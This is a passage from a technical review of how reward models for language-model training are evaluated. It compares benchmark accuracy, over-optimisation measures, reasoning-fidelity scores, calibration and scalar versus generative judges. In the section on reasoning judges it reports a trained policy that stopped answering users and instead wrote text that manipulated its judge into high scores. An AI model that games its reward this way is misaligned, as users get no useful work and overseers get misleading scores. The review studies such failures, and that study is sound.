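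### Whether to test on the policy's own answers

The evidence appears to conflict on whether a benchmark made of the policy's own answers predicts PPO results better. It should if those results depend on how well the reward model judges the policy's answers. Wen and colleagues built test sets from the answers of four models, including the policy, and compared them with the original RewardBench answers. For best-of-N, the policy's own answers gave a lower correlation than the originals (0.64 against 0.75). For PPO, they gave a slightly higher one (0.65 against 0.61), but the difference was no larger than the variation between repeated samples. Wen and colleagues concluded that on-policy answers may be unnecessary, whereas Razin and colleagues found off-policy accuracy misleading.

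The difference probably comes from how each team made its reward models. Wen and colleagues reversed labels at random. A reward model trained on more reversed labels gets worse at judging answers from any source, so almost any test set will rank the ten reward models in roughly the same order. Razin and colleagues instead varied the share of on-policy training pairs, so the reward models that did best on other models' answers tended to do worse on the policy's. Public reward models are trained on answers from many sources, which makes them more like Razin and colleagues' set. A developer choosing among them therefore has good reason to include the policy's own answers in the test.

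Even an on-policy test might not have revealed the lineage problem in Malik and colleagues' PPO runs. Their best-of-N experiment was in effect such a test, because the reward models chose among answers that Tulu 3 8B SFT had written. The three Llama-based reward models beat all the others in that experiment but still trained the same policy badly. Different prompts in the two experiments may explain part of this. The rest must come from something that choosing the best of 16 answers doesn't measure, such as the size of the gaps between scores or how accurately the reward model scores answers that the policy starts to write only during training.

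## Can a cheap test that looks beyond accuracy predict better?

Ranking accuracy is an average over many comparisons, so it can hide the few errors that matter most. Suppose a policy writes 32 answers to a question, 16 right and 16 wrong. A reward model puts one wrong answer at the top and ranks every right answer above the other 15 wrong ones. It orders 94 per cent of the right–wrong pairs correctly, but best-of-32 sampling returns that top-ranked wrong answer.

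*Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) examines how much protection a good agreement score gives against this. It uses data released by Frick and colleagues, in which 13 reward models and a simple length rule each chose among 32 answers on five sets of questions. Nearly every agreement statistic, at its measured value, was compatible with choosing a wrong answer to every question. The actual results were better, but in 30 of the 70 combinations of method and question set, the method did worse than always returning the answer in one fixed position, such as the seventh, with the position chosen in hindsight. With about 500 questions in each set, the best fixed position should beat random choice by at most four or five points through luck, so the methods were of little use in those 30 combinations.

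Researchers have proposed several replacements for accuracy, which differ mainly in how much they need to know about the policy.

### Tests designed to track over-optimisation

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) argues against designing a benchmark to match the results of one kind of training, because those results depend so much on the training method. Malik and colleagues similarly note that a benchmark's correlation with downstream performance depends on which tasks a researcher picks. Kim and colleagues try to predict the degree of over-optimisation instead.

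They measure it with best-of-N sampling on 500 maths problems, with up to 1,024 answers to each. One curve shows how the quality of the selected answer changes with N when the true reward makes the selection. A second curve shows the same when the reward model makes it. They fit both to the parabola that Gao and colleagues found for best-of-N, then calculate

γ = area between the two curves / area under the true-reward curve

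A perfect reward model has a γ of 0. Suppose the true-reward curve is d × (4 − d) and the reward model's is d × (4 − 2d), where d is the square root of the KL and runs from 0 to 2. Selecting with the true reward improves the answers over the whole range, while selecting with the reward model improves them until d = 1 and then loses all of the gain by d = 2. The area between the curves is 8/3 and the area under the true-reward curve is 16/3, so γ is 0.5.

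This measure predicted PPO results well, with an r² (the square of the correlation) above 0.7. It also predicted best-of-64 results, but that is less impressive because γ comes from best-of-N sampling, partly on the same problems. γ also takes a lot of compute, since it requires more than 500,000 scored answers per reward model, about 70 times as many as RewardBench 2.

The team therefore looked for small test sets on which a reward model's score would track γ. They compared 16 designs using 14 reward models and two policies, Llama 3 8B Instruct and a maths model based on Mistral 7B. The table gives the r² between the test score and γ for seven of the designs.

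| Right answers | Wrong answers | Mistral maths policy | Llama 3 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One written by a person | One from GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from Qwen1.5-7B | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One GPT-4o answer in three styles | 0.21 | 0.07 |
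| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The design in the top row, which RewardBench uses for maths, produced scores with almost no relation to γ. Length is probably part of the reason. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could often pick the right answer by its length. Kim and colleagues conclude that right and wrong answers should differ as little as possible except in correctness. They also recommend comparing several answers per prompt, which fits Wen and colleagues' finding that extra answers help more than extra prompts. They recommend taking those answers from many different models. Restyling one answer three times added very little variety.

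Kim and colleagues also warn against making γ the goal. One benchmark design had an r² close to 0.9 with γ but only 0.74 with PPO results, while another reached more than 0.83 with PPO. They see this as an example of Goodhart's law, since a benchmark tuned to match γ perfectly may fit only the set-up in which they measured γ. The advice is sensible, but the evidence is thin, because they ran PPO with only ten reward models for one policy and nine for the other. With ten models, an r² of 0.74 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.25 to 0.93.

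The best way to score a test may also depend on how the developer will use the reward model. Scores that required the right answer to beat every wrong one tracked best-of-N results closely but PPO results less well. Kim and colleagues suggest that PPO depends more on a stable signal than on ranking answers in exactly the right order.

They tried the same recipe on code and safety, using nine reward models and best-of-16 sampling. The test predicted results better than RewardBench or RM-Bench in both areas. In safety, RM-Bench scores had a strong negative correlation with the results. They didn't run PPO in either area, and all the policies date from 2024 or earlier.

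### Ignoring harmless errors

A developer can build Kim and colleagues' test sets without knowing anything about the policy. Harm-aware accuracy, which *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proposes, adds one fact about it: the average score that the reward model gives to the policy's own answers to the same prompt. It is the share of test items where

highest score of any rejected answer < the larger of (score of the preferred answer, policy's average score)

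Suppose a reward model scores the preferred answer at 0.2 and the rejected one at 0.5. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error. If the policy's own answers score 1.0 on average, harm-aware accuracy does not count it, because both answers score below that average and training should make both less likely. If the policy's answers average 0.3, harm-aware accuracy does count it, because training would push the policy towards the rejected answer.

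This rule also misses some harmful errors. If the preferred answer is excellent, scoring it below the average pushes the policy away from it, but the item still counts as correct. A reward model that overrated everything the policy wrote would get a perfect score.

The test takes little extra work. The team sampled 10 answers to each of 500 prompts, and a developer can reuse those answers for every reward model under test.

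The paper tests the metric on four small policies with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The team trained each policy three times with each of 13 reward models, using UltraFeedback prompts and ArmoRM as the ground truth. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in ground truth reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but every correlation was below 0.4, and some were negative. Similar patterns appeared with another dataset, another ground truth model and a GPT model as the judge. Another version of the metric gave more weight to answers the policy was likely to write, but this didn't consistently help.

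The detailed results for the two Llama policies and one OLMo policy show that the improvement was uneven. The table gives rank correlations calculated from the published scores, then the gain from the reward model each metric would have picked.

| Policy | Correlation, ordinary accuracy | Correlation, harm-aware | Gain from ordinary accuracy's pick | Gain from harm-aware pick | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
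| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.278 | 0.374 | 0.374 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | 0.39 | 0.376 | 0.457 | 0.457 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.18 | 0.236 | 0.218 | 0.281 |

Choosing by harm-aware accuracy gave GRM-Llama3.2-3B for all three policies. It was the best of the 13 reward models for both Llama policies but the third worst for OLMo.

Harm-aware accuracy also gave no warning of the one severe failure. Training Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with InternLM2-1.8B lowered the ground truth reward by 1.945, while the other 12 reward models all raised it by between 0.35 and 0.46. The same InternLM2 model gave OLMo its largest gain, yet its harm-aware accuracy was nearly identical for the two policies, at 0.850 for Llama and 0.854 for OLMo.

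The team calculated all these accuracy figures on prompts used in training. On RewardBench 2 prompts, both kinds of accuracy were much worse predictors, with negative correlations. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, choosing by harm-aware accuracy would then have meant picking the reward model with the second-smallest gain of the 13. The paper suggests that such metrics fall short because benchmarks often lack the prompts and answers that matter in training, and because a ranking gives little information about how much better one answer is than another.

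### Checking the reasons as well as the verdict

A developer can check the reasons a generative reward model writes for its verdicts without sampling anything from the policy. In an example from *R-Align*, a user says that a presentation went terribly. One answer is sympathetic and gives advice in a bulleted list, while the other is clinical and blames the user for not practising. The reward model picks the sympathetic answer, but only because a list is easy to scan. A policy trained on such verdicts might learn to write lists rather than to be sympathetic.

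*R-Align* calls this spurious correctness: the verdict is right, but the reasons don't match a reference explanation. Its fidelity score is the share of all items where both the verdict and the reasons are right, so

fidelity score = accuracy × (1 − share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons)

On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B had an accuracy of 74.7 per cent, but 59.0 per cent of its correct verdicts had the wrong reasons, so its fidelity score was 30.6. Qwen3-14B had almost the same accuracy (74.1 per cent) but a fidelity score of 44.5. Of the two, only the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

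The test requires a reference explanation for each item and a strong model to compare it with the reward model's reasons. Google's Gemini 3 Pro prepared the explanations and made the comparisons. For HelpSteer3, it combined several human reviewers' comments, and for the other two benchmarks, it wrote an explanation after seeing the correct verdict. It then listed the points that decided each verdict and checked whether the reward model had found them. A developer pays for the references once, then pays for one judgement per item for each new reward model.

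The R-Align team trained a Qwen3-8B policy with each of seven reward models and averaged its results over eight tests of maths, science, coding, instruction following and chat. The published correlations between those averages and the benchmark scores are remarkably high for fidelity and low for accuracy. But the low figures for accuracy depend heavily on RRM-32B, as recalculating them without it shows:

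| Benchmark | Accuracy, all seven | Fidelity, all seven | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Fidelity still does better on every benchmark, but with six reward models the remaining differences could easily be chance. The strongest evidence for the fidelity score is therefore that it identified one very bad reward model that accuracy missed. This is useful because avoiding a collapse may matter more to a developer than choosing between two good candidates.

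The seven reward models were also closely related, since six were versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The team had trained two of those six specifically to give the right reasons, and these two produced the best policies, averaging 59.7 and 61.7, compared with 57.6 and 59.4 for versions rewarded only for correct verdicts. But fidelity didn't always predict the better policy. Rewarding Qwen3-14B for verdicts alone lowered its fidelity score on HelpSteer3 from 44.5 to 40.1, yet the policy trained with it did slightly better (59.4 against 59.1).

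As in the RIGHTDIFF experiment, the test may penalise a sound reason that the reference leaves out. R-Align argues that this is rare, because strong models from several companies mostly agree with the references. Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the references, agreed with them most closely, as expected. Scalar reward models have no equivalent of the fidelity score, because they give no reasons to check.

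### Calibration error

Scalar models can be tested for calibration, which Gehrmann faulted benchmarks for leaving out. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Calibrated Preference Learning* for the reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They turned the scores of the four answers to each prompt into probabilities with an extension of the Bradley–Terry formula, in which each answer's probability of being the best is exp(its score) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all four.

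They then grouped predictions with similar probabilities and compared each group with what actually happened:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of predictions in the group) × |actual frequency − average predicted probability|

If half of the predictions give a probability of 90 per cent and come true 80 per cent of the time, and the other half give 60 per cent and come true 60 per cent of the time, the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. The calculation doesn't use the policy, and it takes almost no extra compute because it reuses the benchmark's scores.

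Thies and colleagues found that better-calibrated reward models tended to rank higher on the leaderboard, though not always. The link was strongest for the Focus and Safety sections and weakest for maths and precise instruction following. They suggest that a small slip in maths can make the whole answer wrong, so a reward model's confidence is a poorer guide to correctness there.

Thies and colleagues trained no policies, so none of this shows that calibration predicts training results, a question they leave to future work. A close match with the leaderboard isn't obviously a good sign either, because leaderboard scores poorly predict PPO results among good reward models. Calibration should also matter less for best-of-N sampling and GRPO than for some other methods, because doubling every score changes the calibration error but doesn't affect either method.

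### Predicting the policy without training it

A more ambitious approach is to predict the trained policy itself. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, do this by combining policies that developers have already trained on other rewards. The method starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, the same one that DPO uses. If a new reward equals a × (reward 1) + b × (reward 2), its best policy is proportional to

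reference × (policy 1 / reference)^a × (policy 2 / reference)^b

where each term is the probability that the model gives to an answer.

Suppose the reference model writes answers X and Y equally often. A policy trained on one reward writes X four times as often as Y, and a policy trained on another writes X two-thirds as often. If a new reward is the average of these two, the predicted ratio of X to Y is √(4 × 2/3), or about 1.6, so a policy trained on it should write X about 62 per cent of the time.

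In practice, the weights a and b are unknown for a new reward model, so PoEM estimates them. It has the new reward model score a small set of sampled answers, then uses regression to find the weights that best reproduce those scores from how much each earlier training run changed the answers' probabilities. To generate text, PoEM combines the predictions of the reference model and the earlier policies for each token.

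Policies trained on different rewards may behave similarly, even though most new rewards are not exact combinations of old ones. Hamidieh and colleagues trained 20 policies on 20 different programmed rewards, such as formality or readability. The policies' behaviour changed along only about half as many independent directions as the rewards did. A new reward may therefore push a policy in a direction that earlier training has already covered. A coverage score estimates this in advance. It uses a regression to predict the new reward's scores from the old policies, then measures how much of the variation in those scores the regression explains on held-out answers.

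In one test, the team predicted the result of PPO with the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2. They used five policies, all starting from Qwen3-0.6B and trained with smaller reward models from the same family. The larger reward model scored only the small sample. The predicted policy matched the reward gain of a policy actually trained with the larger model. It was also closer to that policy in KL divergence than the policy from a second training run was.

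This was a fairly easy case, because each of the five earlier policies reached most of the reward gain on its own. With nine policies trained with reward models from other groups instead, the prediction recovered less of the gain but was still closer to the trained policy than any of the nine.

Hamidieh and colleagues also made 50 predictions for rewards that they had left out of three sets of policies. They counted a prediction as a failure if it recovered less than half of the reward gain and was no closer to the trained policy than the reference model was. Of the 23 predictions with better coverage, 3 failed, compared with 15 of the other 27. The coverage score is therefore a useful warning, but a developer can't apply one cut-off everywhere, because in another set, predictions with coverage near zero still recovered more than half of the gain.

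The main drawback is having to train an initial set of policies. The Skywork prediction needed five PPO runs, so a developer saves training runs only after testing more than five new reward models on the same starting policy. A different starting policy would need a new set, and the team hasn't tested whether predictions hold when the training prompts change. All the text policies had 0.6 billion parameters, except for some with 1.7 billion in an experiment on using software tools.

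PoEM also leaves the developer with a policy to evaluate. Hamidieh and colleagues checked how well this policy scored under the new reward model and how closely it resembled the trained policy, but not whether PoEM's predictions would rank several reward models by the true quality of their policies. They acknowledge that a policy may learn to exploit a rare flaw in the new reward model that doesn't appear in the sampled answers. That is a serious gap, because over-optimisation is one of the main things a developer would want the preview to show.

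### One ranking or many

A test that uses the policy predicts something closer to what a developer wants to know, but its results apply only to that policy, so a public leaderboard with one column of scores can't report them.

The experiments on harm-aware accuracy show a limit on how well a single ranking of reward models can predict gains across different policies. When the 13 reward models were ranked by the gain each produced, the orders for the two Llama policies were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.78. OLMo's order had a correlation of only 0.24 with the smaller Llama policy's order and 0.13 with the larger one's. If two orders have a correlation of r, no single ranking can have a correlation above √((1 + r)/2) with both. For OLMo and the larger Llama policy, that limit is about 0.75.

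Ordinary accuracy had correlations of −0.21 and 0.14 with the gains for those two policies, far below the limit. Differences between policies therefore explain only part of its failure, and a better general test could still help. Noise also explains some of the shortfall. For the larger Llama policy, nine of the 13 gains lay between 0.268 and 0.290, and repeated runs with the same reward model often varied by about as much as the gaps between those nine, so no test could rank them reliably.

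The close match between the two Llama policies suggests that a leaderboard could compromise by reporting separate results for each common family of starting policies. Developers with an unusual or private starting policy would still have to run the test themselves and repeat it whenever that policy changed.

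## Do higher-scoring kinds of reward model train better policies?

A developer who distrusts every metric can still train one policy with each kind of reward and compare the policies. Several teams have done this, and their results conflict. Changing the kind of reward usually also changes something else, such as the training data, the size of the reward model or the amount of compute.

### An early comparison

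*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiments described in the *RLHF roundup*, which used a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. On each of five preference datasets, the researchers trained one policy with DPO and another with PPO, then averaged each policy's results on 11 tests. PPO scored higher on all five datasets, but only by 0.7 points on average. Compared with DPO, it gained most on coding (2.9 points) and lost 2.5 points on truthfulness. Both methods used the same labelled pairs and the same starting model, but PPO took more computing because it also needed a reward model and had to generate new answers. The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of method, as DPO policies trained on 14 different datasets scored from 51.5 to 61.0.

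The team then ran PPO with four scalar reward models of different sizes, trained either on UltraFeedback alone or on a larger mixture. The starting policy scored 56.8 on average and 46.0 on maths.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Gain from best-of-16 | Policy's average after PPO | Policy's maths score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 5.8 | 62.2 | 53.0 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 7.3 | 61.6 | 51.0 |
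| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 10.3 | 62.8 | 58.0 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 9.5 | 61.8 | 51.5 |

The reward model with the highest RewardBench score trained the worst of the four policies. The larger UltraFeedback model helped by only 0.6 points, and most of that gain came from maths. All the PPO prompts came from UltraFeedback, which may have suited the two reward models trained only on that dataset.

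### Judges that reason and judges that don't

The most detailed comparison of generative reward models is *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026). It compares two kinds of generative judge, verdict-only and reasoning, trained to pick the better of two short stories, and includes no scalar models.

The team took pairs of stories written for the same prompt, counted the one with more Reddit votes as better, and trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 pairs. This model, called Gold, is itself a verdict-only judge, and it agreed with the votes on 79 per cent of held-out pairs. Gold then labelled about 21,800 other pairs, which the team used to train smaller Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The verdict-only judges learned to imitate Gold's verdicts directly, while the reasoning judges learned through GRPO, with a reward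 for reaching the same verdict as Gold.

The policies are also Qwen3 models. They are trained with online DPO, so the training pairs change as the policy does. At each step the policy writes two new stories for each of 192 prompts, and the judge compares each pair twice, once in each order. The program drops pairs whose two verdicts cancel out and makes a DPO update on the rest.

To follow the policy's quality, the team saved its stories for a fixed set of prompts every ten steps. Gold compared stories from different snapshots, and the team converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess:

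P(Gold prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(rating of A − rating of B)/400))

A lead of 100 points means Gold prefers A's stories 64 per cent of the time. The team fitted ratings separately for each group of snapshots, so ratings can't be compared across groups.

With a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, training the judge raised the policy's peak rating from 476 to 961 for verdict-only judges and from 542 to 803 for reasoning judges. But the policy with the trained reasoning judge was then over-optimised. Its rating fell from its peak at step 320 to 501 by step 460, while its rating from its own judge kept rising, from 1,808 to 1,972. At step 450 it was ahead of the policy with the off-the-shelf reasoning judge, by 577 to 414, but at step 460 it was behind, by 501 to 542. Because the ratings changed so much in ten steps, the final order is weak evidence of which policy was better.

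On held-out pairs of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with Gold more often than the verdict-only judges did at every size. But policies trained with the verdict-only judges usually reached a higher peak rating. The table gives the verdict-only judge's lead, its 95 per cent interval, and how often Gold should prefer the verdict-only policy's stories given that lead.

| Policy | Judge | Verdict-only lead | 95% interval | Implied preference |
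|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 | 45% |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 | 66% |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 | 56% |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 | 70% |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 | 69% |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 | 56% |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 | 82% |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 | 85% |

The verdict-only judges won seven of the eight comparisons despite using much less compute per verdict. Their policies also dropped less between peak and final snapshot, losing an average of 60 points, compared with 130 for the reasoning judges' policies.

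The most accurate version of a single judge wasn't always the best to train on either. The team saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at seven points in its training, as its accuracy rose from 59.7 to 82.3 per cent. The sixth version, at 79.2 per cent, trained a better policy than the seventh. It is hard to say how much better, because the surviving plot shows fitted curves instead of the raw ratings.

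Other choices mattered at least as much as the kind of judge. Verdict-only judges had an average lead of 107 points, measured by the average of a policy's five best snapshots. In a formula fitted to the results, doubling the size of a verdict-only judge was associated with a gain of 136 points on the same measure. In a separate experiment, changing β, the setting that holds the policy near its reference model, moved the peak from 357 to 1,122.

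### When the grader resembles the judge

The verdict-only lead is based on ratings from Gold, which is itself a verdict-only Qwen3 model, so the winning judges may just share more of its preferences. Raychev and colleagues checked this by asking a different and much larger Qwen3 model to compare stories from the best snapshots in two of the eight settings, those with 4-billion and 14-billion-parameter judges. It preferred the verdict-only policy's story in 42 of 80 comparisons, which the paper calls inconclusive. But Gold's ratings implied that the verdict-only policies would win about 60 of the 80, which suggests that Gold overstates their lead.

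The stories also give reason to doubt that the ratings reflect good creative writing. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, 94 per cent of the verdict-only policy's stories at its peak had the same opening line.

Even if Gold were a perfect grader, the experiment wouldn't isolate the effect of written reasoning, because the two kinds of judge also differed in training method. Each configuration ran only once, and the intervals in the table cover noise in Gold's comparisons but not variation between runs. The team had to reconstruct parts of the record from stored files and could not recover the exact settings of every run.

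An experiment at Meta and Yale got the opposite result. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as the simulated ground truth in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their judges, again Qwen3 models, scored single answers from 0 to 9. The judges without reasoning learned to predict GPT-OSS-120B's scores. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate both its written reasoning and its scores, then trained further with GRPO. They used each judge to train policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters, also with GRPO.

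Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge eventually over-optimised, whatever the judge's size. Policies trained with reasoning judges kept getting higher scores from the ground truth model. The judges' agreement with that model on fixed answers would not have predicted this. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9, yet training with the smaller judge led to far higher ground truth scores. Giving the 14-billion-parameter judge a rubric for each prompt raised its agreement to 89.7 but didn't prevent over-optimisation.

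When the team read the answers, they found that a Llama policy with one of the highest scores had stopped doing what users asked and instead wrote text that manipulated the judge. This worked on other judges too. On Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's answers to those of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 per cent of the time. The reasoning judges had therefore done best on the chosen measure while training a policy that was useless to its users.

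The reasoning judges also lost their advantage when they learned through GRPO alone, without imitating the ground truth model's reasoning. Agreement fell only from 85.9 to 85.1 for judges with 4 billion parameters, but the policies over-optimised just as they had with non-reasoning judges.

In both studies, the judges most like the grader did best. Gold gave verdicts without reasoning, and it gave higher ratings to policies trained with verdict-only judges. GPT-OSS-120B reasoned, and it gave higher ratings to policies trained with judges that had copied its reasoning. Reasoning judges trained only with GRPO, the method that Raychev and colleagues used, did poorly in both studies. This doesn't prove that the resemblance caused either result, but it means neither study is good evidence about which kind of judge would produce policies that satisfy people.

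### The same judge with a different reward formula

*RRC* comes closer to a fair test of scalar against generative reward models. For each comparison, the team built both kinds on the same Llama model, with 3 or 8 billion parameters, and trained them on the same 40,500 preference labels from HelpSteer3. They then used each reward model to train the same policy with GRPO.

The generative models were clearly better at judging pairs of answers on benchmarks, but most of that advantage disappeared in training when the team used a common formula for the reward. In this formula, the judge compares each new answer with one reference answer, and the reward is the probability it gives to the verdict that the new answer is better. The judge's written reasoning usually settles the verdict, so the probability is close to 0 or 1. In a related model that assessed single answers, 88 per cent of the probabilities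 were below 0.1 or above 0.9. Two answers that both beat the reference therefore get almost the same reward, even if one is much better.

The team instead bases an answer's reward on how many others it beats, either among the policy's eight answers to a prompt or among eight fixed answers that a reference policy wrote before training. If one answer beats seven of the fixed answers and another beats five, their rewards are 0.7 and 0.5. The table shows the results for 8-billion-parameter reward models and a Llama policy that reasons before answering.

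| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench | MATH-500 | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 27.4 | 46.6 | 38.8 | – |
| Scalar score | 33.2 | 49.8 | 42.0 | 8.2 |
| Generative, verdict probability | 35.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 | 10.5 |
| Generative, wins among the eight answers | 38.7 | 56.6 | 46.4 | 13.2 |
| Generative, wins against fixed answers | 39.4 | 58.1 | 47.8 | 10.6 |

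The formula used to compute the reward made more difference than the kind of reward model. With the probability formula, the generative model beat the scalar one on AlpacaEval 2 but lost on the other two tests. When the same generative model's reward came from wins instead, it led on all three.

Across six combinations of policy, reward model size and answering style, the policy rewarded for wins against fixed answers also beat the scalar model's policy on all five of the paper's tests. Two tests, on maths and general knowledge, have known correct answers, so similar preferences in the judge and the grader can't explain the whole lead. Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the advantage over the probability formula. When the team gave that formula as many judgements as the win counts used, it reached 32.8 on AlpacaEval 2 with 3-billion-parameter judges, against 35.8 and 36.4 for the two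 ways of counting wins.

The comparison is uneven because the generative models learned from reviewers' written comments as well as their preferences, while the scalar models learned only from the preferences. The paper also didn't try counting wins with a scalar model, which would be easy to do by scoring the eight fixed answers once and counting how many of them each new answer outscores. Without that test, we can't tell how much of the lead comes from using generative models and how much comes from the win-counting formula.

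A small comparison in online shopping also slightly favours a generative reward model. In *SHE* (2025), a system for judging whether products match a search, adding a scalar reward model raised the main accuracy measure from 77.04 to 77.31, and adding a generative one raised it to 77.66. With about 13,000 examples, the 0.35-point gap between the two could easily be due to chance.

### Several reward sources for one policy

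Two papers compare a wider range of rewards by using each one to label pairs of answers, then training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on those pairs with DPO. The earlier paper, *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025), tests checklists, a form of rubric. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrote a list of yes-or-no requirements for each prompt and graded answers against it, and small programs helped grade the requirements that code could check. Chen and colleagues later extended the comparison to their RIGHTDIFF models, which derive a rubric from the differences between two answers.

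| Source of the preference labels | IFEval | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 77.3 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork, 27B scalar | 76.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM, 8B scalar | 76.0 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| 72B judge, no checklist | 75.2 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| 72B judge with checklist | 78.6 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |
| RIGHTDIFF, 4B | – | – | 53.8 | 41.6 |
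| RIGHTDIFF, 8B | – | – | 56.4 | 42.5 |

Which reward model trained the best policy depended on the test. Training with checklists gave the best results on IFEval and FollowBench, which measure how well a model follows detailed instructions, while training with the Skywork scalar model gave better results on the two tests of general chat. On RewardBench, the checklist method scored well below both scalar models on reasoning and safety, so its score there would have poorly predicted how well it trains models to follow instructions.

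The checklist judge was much larger than either scalar model. It took 92 hours to grade the answers on a machine with eight H100 chips, while each DPO run took about three hours on a similar machine. The same 72-billion-parameter model without a checklist made the policy worse on most of the tests, so size alone doesn't explain the checklist judge's results. FollowBench, like the checklist reward, scores answers by the requirements they meet, which may explain part of the checklist's lead on that test.

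RIGHTDIFF's 8-billion-parameter model has the highest scores on both chat tests, but its lead over Skywork on the adjusted AlpacaEval is one point, or about eight of the test's 805 prompts. Chen and colleagues also seem not to have rerun the older methods. Their figures for the starting policy and all five earlier reward sources match those of Viswanathan and colleagues to the decimal, and they describe the judge without a checklist as GPT-4o, although the earlier team used a Qwen model. The comparison may therefore reflect differences between the two teams' training runs as well as between reward models.

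Chen and colleagues' comparison also leaves out the strongest scalar competitor, Skywork-Reward-V2. They report that RIGHTDIFF beats all open reward models on the average of RewardBench and RM-Bench. Its 8-billion-parameter version scores 86.1 on RewardBench and 76.1 on RM-Bench. But Wu and colleagues list scores more than six points higher on both benchmarks for the Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on the same Qwen3 base. Chen and colleagues' own results give little reason to think such a model would train a worse policy. Policies trained with the older Skywork scalar model, the smaller RIGHTDIFF model and RubricRM, another generative model, all had the same average chat score, 47.1.

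### Whether any kind has a clear lead

No kind of reward model has a lead that survives all these checks. The table sets out what each comparison between kinds held fixed.

| Comparison | Same preference data? | Same size? | Same judging cost? | Policy training | Does the grader resemble one side? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raychev and colleagues: verdict-only or reasoning | Yes | Yes | No | Online DPO | Yes, the verdict-only judges |
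| Meta and Yale: with or without reasoning | Same scores, but reasoning judges also saw the reasoning | In some runs | No | GRPO | Yes, the reasoning judges |
| *RRC*: scalar or generative | Same labels, but generative models also saw comments | Yes | No | GRPO | Not obviously |
| Viswanathan and colleagues: scalar or checklist | No | No | No | DPO | Partly, on FollowBench |
| Chen and colleagues: scalar or RIGHTDIFF | No | No | No | DPO | Not obviously |

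The evidence for training better policies is strongest for generative reward models that set each response's reward by counting its wins against other responses. *RRC* compared them with scalar models of the same size trained on the same labels, and some of its tests had fixed answers. Counting wins from the scalar models' scores in the same way could still shrink or remove the generative models' lead. Better training data could too, since the scalar models in *RRC* learned from about 40,000 pairs and the best public ones learned from 26 million.

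Using larger reward models might shift the results in favor of generative ones, because Wang and colleagues also found that generative models gain more from size on benchmarks. The largest reward models in the *RRC* comparison had 8 billion parameters, and none of the policies in these experiments had more than 13 billion.
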